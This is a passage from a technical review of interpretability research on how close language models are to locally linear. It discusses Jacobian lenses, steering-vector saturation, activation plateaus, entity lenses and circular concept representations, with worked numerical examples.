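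A third possible explanation is that some workspace-like properties come from the averaging the lens uses to select its directions. According to the theory of Ostrow and colleagues, the mean Jacobian favours directions whose effects are strong and consistent across later positions and prompts. We should therefore expect the lens's vectors to work in many contexts, for example.

The lens selects directions by their effect on a word's own score, but this selection can't explain all of the results. Averaging doesn't guarantee that replacing "France" with "China" will also produce the right capital, language and continent. Selection also doesn't explain why directions from averaged hidden states lose most of their effect on two-step questions when the J-space coordinates are held fixed. It does limit any claim that the J-space contains most of a model's reasoning, because the model could rely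 on directions that cancel in the average.

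## How close language models are to locally linear

A Jacobian is guaranteed to be accurate only for tiny changes to the hidden state, but the swaps and steering vectors in the causal tests are large changes. Directions taken from Jacobians should therefore work at full strength only if the model is close to linear around the hidden state being edited. Researchers use "locally linear" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

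### Three meanings of "locally linear"

- **Exact at one input.** Some matrix multiplied by the input gives the model's output for one prompt, as Golden's detached Jacobian does.
- **Accurate over a useful range.** Around one hidden state, the first-order prediction stays close to the true output for changes as large as replacing one concept with another.
- **Shared across prompts.** One matrix, with or without an offset, works for many prompts.

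A matrix can reproduce a function's output exactly at one input and still be inaccurate at others. For example, x² can be written as x times x. Holding one factor constant at x = 3 gives the matrix (3), which is exact there because 3 × 3 = 9. At x = 6, this matrix gives 18 and the ordinary first-order approximation around x = 3 gives 27, but the true output is 36.

First-order predictions can be accurate over a useful range of step sizes within each prompt even when no single matrix works across prompts. Suppose the output is cx, where the rest of the prompt sets c to 3 or −3. Within each prompt, the first-order prediction is exact for a step of any size. But no single value of c works for both prompts, and the average, 0, wrongly predicts that changing x has no effect.

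A shared linear map can exist even when the derivatives are useless. For example, a staircase that rises by one unit for every unit of x has a derivative of 0 on each step, so the first-order approximation predicts no change. But a straight line with slope 1 is never more than one unit away from the staircase, so a regression across prompts would find a linear map that the Jacobians miss.

The three claims also need different evidence. A small reconstruction error shows that a matrix is exact at one input, but in Golden's case the algebra guarantees this. To test the useful range, researchers have to compare the predicted and true outputs as they scale up a realistic displacement, such as the difference between two prompts' hidden states. To test a shared map, they have to build it on some prompts, apply it to others, and check whether edits computed from it change the model's answers.

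### A 32-dimensional model of how a change spreads

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, treat layers as time steps and follow the hidden state at the last token. For each prompt, they hold the hidden states at all earlier positions fixed and linearize each layer's effect on the last token's state. Holding the earlier states fixed adds no error, because a change at the last position can't affect earlier ones. But the method covers only changes made at the last position.

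They add a small multiple of a concept direction, such as the difference of means between toxic and non-toxic comments, before one layer. The gain of that layer is the resulting change in the concept's score at the end of the model, per unit added. They predict the gain by reducing the Jacobian of each remaining layer to 32 directions and multiplying the reduced Jacobians. One of the 32 is the concept direction itself. They find the others by applying average Jacobians to it, which gives the directions that the change produces as it moves through the model. Choosing the others at random gave worse predictions.

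The researchers then measured the gains in the full model on new prompts by adding and subtracting 0.1 times the concept direction. They used ten tasks, including sentiment, question answering, irony and hate speech. The table shows how well the predicted and measured gains agreed across layers, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
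| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that small linear models describe larger language models better than they describe smaller ones. Their evidence comes from three sizes of one old model family, and the trend doesn't hold for every task separately. Correlation also ignores constant factors, so predicted gains of 1, 2 and 3 would correlate perfectly with true gains of 10, 20 and 30.

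The experiment mainly shows that 32 directions per layer can replace the full Jacobian, not that the models are linear over a wide range. The concept directions have length 1, so the steps were 0.1 long. The agreement held over a broad range of step sizes, but the largest the researchers tried was 0.5, while Murphy and Brostow steer with vectors as long as a typical hidden state. For very small steps, calculus already guarantees that the full Jacobians are accurate. The researchers call their model deliberately local, and its matrices differ from prompt to prompt, with only the 32 directions shared.

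The linear model was useful for planning interventions. If the layers have gains h and we push by amounts u, the total effect is h · u, and making u proportional to h reaches a target with the smallest sum of squared pushes. With gains of 1 and 3 and a target of 1, the best pushes are 0.1 and 0.3, whose squares sum to 0.1. The sum is 0.125 for equal pushes of 0.25 and 1 for a push at the weaker layer alone. When the researchers tested such interventions in the full GPT-2-large, the linear model's choice of pushes always had the smallest sum or tied for it. Equal pushes at every layer generally had a sum about two to five times as large.

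### How far the prediction holds

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) measured the error of the first-order prediction over realistic distances. Garg and Beck damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences, and studied when models with 1 to 32 billion weights still answered correctly. They took the last token's hidden state for the clean prompt and moved it 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the way to its value for the damaged prompt. At each point, they compared the true change in an output score with the first-order prediction.

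At 25 per cent, the prediction was close for all prompts. At 100 per cent, it was still fairly close for prompts where the model had recovered from the damage, but the errors were much larger for those where it had not. Garg and Beck give the ratio between the two groups' errors as about eight in one passage and about four in another.

The error of a linear approximation should grow faster than the step. If the slope along a given direction is g and the curvature (second derivative) is κ, a step of length s has a predicted change of gs and an error of about ½κs². To keep the error below 10 per cent of the prediction, s must be less than 0.2g/κ. The usable radius is therefore smaller where the curvature is large, as Yan and colleagues point out.

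Larger displacements alone could explain why the ratio between the failed and recovered prompts' errors grew from about two at 25 per cent of the displacement to about four at 100 per cent. The growth therefore doesn't show that the failed prompts also have greater curvature, as Garg and Beck argue. If the errors were purely quadratic, the ratio would be the same at every fraction, whatever its cause, so a growing ratio requires higher-order terms. Suppose that every prompt has an error of s² + s³ at distance s, and that failed prompts move by 2 and recovered ones by 1. The ratio is then 4.8 at a quarter of the way and 6 at the end.

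The errors also grew with depth, whereas the error of the mean Jacobian falls as the source layer approaches the output. This difference probably comes from the size of the displacements. The damage affects earlier words, so the last token's state hardly moves in the first layer and moves further in later layers as attention brings in information from those words.

Training can change how linear a model is. Garg and Beck fine-tuned a small attention-only model on number sequences in which half of the positions were corrupted. Before fine-tuning, the model got half of the answers right at 40 per cent corruption; afterwards, it did so at 90 per cent. The prediction error relative to the size of the displacement also fell.

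#### Linear growth and flat regions

*Chaos in reason* (2026) measured how the size of a disturbance in later layers depends on its starting size. The fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007, where a linear response gives 1. This is a weaker test of linearity than comparing predicted and true outputs, because it ignores the direction of the change. A nonlinear map that rotated each disturbance by an angle that grew with its size would also have an exponent of 1.

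Other experiments found that small changes to a hidden state have little effect on later layers. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned the hidden state at layer 2 towards a chosen direction without changing its length and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. In six models with up to 9 billion weights, the response stayed nearly flat for small turns and then rose more steeply. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) links such regions to classes of very similar outputs and suggests that they are much larger than the linear pieces of a ReLU network.

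These findings are compatible with *Chaos in reason* if the response on a plateau is small but proportional to the disturbance. The Jacobian would then be accurate on the plateau and underestimate the response beyond it, much as on the staircase. This may partly explain why Hernandez and colleagues had to multiply their averaged matrices by a constant greater than 1, although normalization can also explain it.

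Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compared single concepts with mixtures of two. Under a Jacobian J, the squared size of the response to a change v is vᵀJᵀJv, so the changes just large enough to break the plateau should lie on an ellipse, which has an exponent of 2. The fitted exponent was about 2 for random directions and principal components, but about 2.3 for directions such as wealth and gender, which they built from differences of means. For wealth and gender it was 2.40, which means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 6 per cent further than either one alone to break the plateau. This effect is small, but the Jacobian at a single point can't reproduce it. The researchers think models correct small errors that don't match any concept.

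#### Parts that have more effect than the whole

The first-order approximation also affects how we should interpret swaps. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when we split a change to a hidden state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole change. But one part's effect can be larger than the total if the other parts have an opposing effect.

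Changing a hidden state along one direction can affect the output more than replacing the whole state, so a stronger effect does not necessarily mean that a direction represents the concept better. For example, suppose that replacing a hidden state changes it by (2, 1) and that the output's derivative is (0, 1), so the output rises by 1. Keeping only the part of the change along (0.53, 0.85) raises the output by 1.62, and the rest lowers it by 0.62. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to flip the sentiment of film reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole last hidden state.

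### Linearity inside a single feed-forward block

A change passes through less computation within a single block. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the inputs of a feed-forward block and another on its outputs, each describing a token with 32 active features. They added a penalty on the Jacobian from the input features to the output features, so that each output feature depends on few input features.

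The full Jacobian would have about a trillion entries for a batch of 1,000 tokens with 32,000 features on each side. But only the active features matter, which leaves 32 × 32 entries per token. The researchers also derived a formula for these entries, so they didn't need backward passes. Training the pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

The Jacobian penalty affects derivatives, so it removes real dependencies only if a small derivative also means that a large change has little effect. To check this, the researchers subtracted 1 from an input feature (the median value of these features is 2.5) and measured the change in an output feature. For 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs in one block of Pythia-410m, the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly. Most relations between pairs of features were straight lines, and many of the rest were zero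 up to a threshold and a straight line after it. The penalty increased the share of straight lines.

This is good evidence that the blocks are close to linear over a useful range, since the step is 40 per cent of a typical value. But the evidence covers only one block and one feature at a time, without attention. The penalty pushes most derivatives close to zero, so some of the matches may be between two numbers near zero. The tests also use an older type of feed-forward block. In many recent models, the block multiplies two branches together, which adds another source of curvature.

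### Why strong steering leaves the linear range

The final normalization limits steering even when no other computation follows. Suppose the hidden state has length 1, we add a perpendicular direction d with strength α, and a token's score is the state's component along d after rescaling to length 1. The true score is α/√(1 + α²), while the first-order prediction is α.

| Strength relative to the state's length | Predicted score | True score | Overestimate |
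|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 7% |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 39% |
| 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.88 | 115% |

The score never exceeds 1, however large α becomes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of saturation for changes just before the final normalization. The effect was already saturating when the added vector was about as long as the hidden state. The last three strengths in the table come from that paper's experiments.

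Steering at an earlier layer also changes what the later blocks compute. Each block normalizes its input, so at a strength of 1.90 the original state makes up only 22 per cent of the squared length of what the next block receives. That block then computes its attention pattern and gates mostly from the steering vector, and the derivatives at the original state give no information about how the model behaves on such an input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that these states fall outside what the later layers encountered in training, which would explain incoherent text. The strength needed may also vary between prompts, so one setting could be too weak for some and too strong for others.

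Even so, the effect of steering on behaviour can rise steadily over a useful range. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards five moral concepts. A straight line explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the response for care, fairness and sanctity, and at least 90 per cent for the other two. However, a good straight-line fit doesn't show that the slope equals the derivative at zero steering strength. An average over many questions can also look straight when each answer changes abruptly at a different strength.

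### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues tested whether a matrix that isn't built for any particular relation can show which relations are linear. Their entity lens uses the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filled with a few reference entities of one type, such as countries. They average the Jacobians from the entity's hidden state to the last hidden state and multiply the average by a new entity's hidden state. Applying the unembedding matrix to the result ranks the tokens the model is likely to output about the new entity.

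Another version subtracts each reference entity's hidden state from the new entity's before multiplying. This is meant to show what is distinctive about an entity, such as "vodka" for Russia instead of "Europe". But the subtraction also removes answers that the new entity shares with the references. For French speakers, the median rank of "French" worsened from 47 with eight non-French reference people to 665 with eight French ones. Without the subtraction, it stayed between 55 and 82 for all the reference sets tested.

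For each of 28 relations, the researchers measured how highly the lens ranked Olmo 3 7B's own answers and compared this with the faithfulness of the relation's map. The lens uses the same layer for every relation and no information about the relation or its possible answers. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the version with subtraction, and it rose to 0.78 after the researchers controlled for how many subjects share each answer and how common the answer tokens are. Leaving out one type of subject at a time gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

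Rohweder and colleagues infer that a relation is linearly decodable mainly when the subject's hidden state already makes the answer prominent. On this view, a country's capital is easier to decode than a person's father because the model associates the country's name more strongly with the answer. To check this, they let the model write freely about each subject. Across 14 relations, how often the model mentioned the right object correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked that object in its top five.

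The correlation doesn't prove this explanation, as they acknowledge, and it is weaker in six other models, where it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. On Qwen3 8B, the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens (0.79 against 0.66). The entity lens is much better at predicting which relations are linear than which facts are. Within a single relation, its ranking of the answers had a median correlation of only 0.24 with the relation map's ranking.

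A more direct test of a shared matrix is to replace a relation's matrix with the entity lens and keep the relation's offset. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Entity lens | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

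One matrix therefore works almost as well as the specialized ones for two facts about athletes but much less well for two facts about countries.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether a relation map works on parts of a hierarchy that weren't used to build it. They built maps that take a place to the larger place containing it, using places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on places in Asia and Africa. They did the same for people, organizations, organisms and research topics, with a separate map for each level of the hierarchy. They inverted the maps to get concept directions, as Chanin and colleagues do.

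On Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent for 52 to 93 per cent of the test items, depending on the domain. A support vector machine identified it for 36 to 72 per cent, although it was trained on part of the test data. Edits with the directions made the new parent more probable than the original in 35 to 67 per cent of cases. The hierarchies took up about 150 to 250 dimensions of the hidden state, which tended to differ between domains. A map for places can therefore extend to new continents, but is unlikely to work for organisms.

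### Concepts on curves and circles

When models represent a concept in a circle, as they do the days of the week, no single steering vector can move every value to the next one. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is closer to Wednesday than to Friday.

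A fixed matrix, however, can move each day to the next one. The matrix with rows (0.62, −0.78) and (0.78, 0.62) does this by turning every point by a seventh of a circle. Circular concepts are therefore evidence against using a single steering vector for the whole circle, but not against linear maps between layers. For example, in the toy tasks of Ostrow and colleagues, the optimal predictor represents each ring variable with waves around its ring. Until new evidence arrives, it updates each wave by turning and shrinking it, which is a linear operation.

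Steering along a curve needs a direction that depends on the starting point. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this for models that generate images from text. A trained encoder e gives the position e(x) of a hidden state x on a curve γ, and the steering vector is

v(x) = γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If the curve is a straight line with direction w, this equals αw for every x, which is ordinary steering. On a circle, the same α gives a different vector at each point.

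*Curveball Steering* (2026) found a similar problem in language models. The researchers split the hidden states from a data set about corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in substantially different directions from the vector for the whole data set. A curved representation would produce this result, but so would clusters that differ in topic or wording, since a difference of means captures those differences too.

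*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the effect of steering with how easily a concept can be read through the model's own unembedding. For 24 families of binary concepts, the rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Steering had no effect in layers where the concept could be detected by a nonlinear probe but not read through the unembedding.

The paper attributes these failures to nonlinear encoding. But a concept can have a direction in an early layer that the unembedding can't read, which is why the logit lens fails there. Steering with the J-lens vector for the concept at the same layer would help distinguish the two explanations, since that vector accounts for the later layers.
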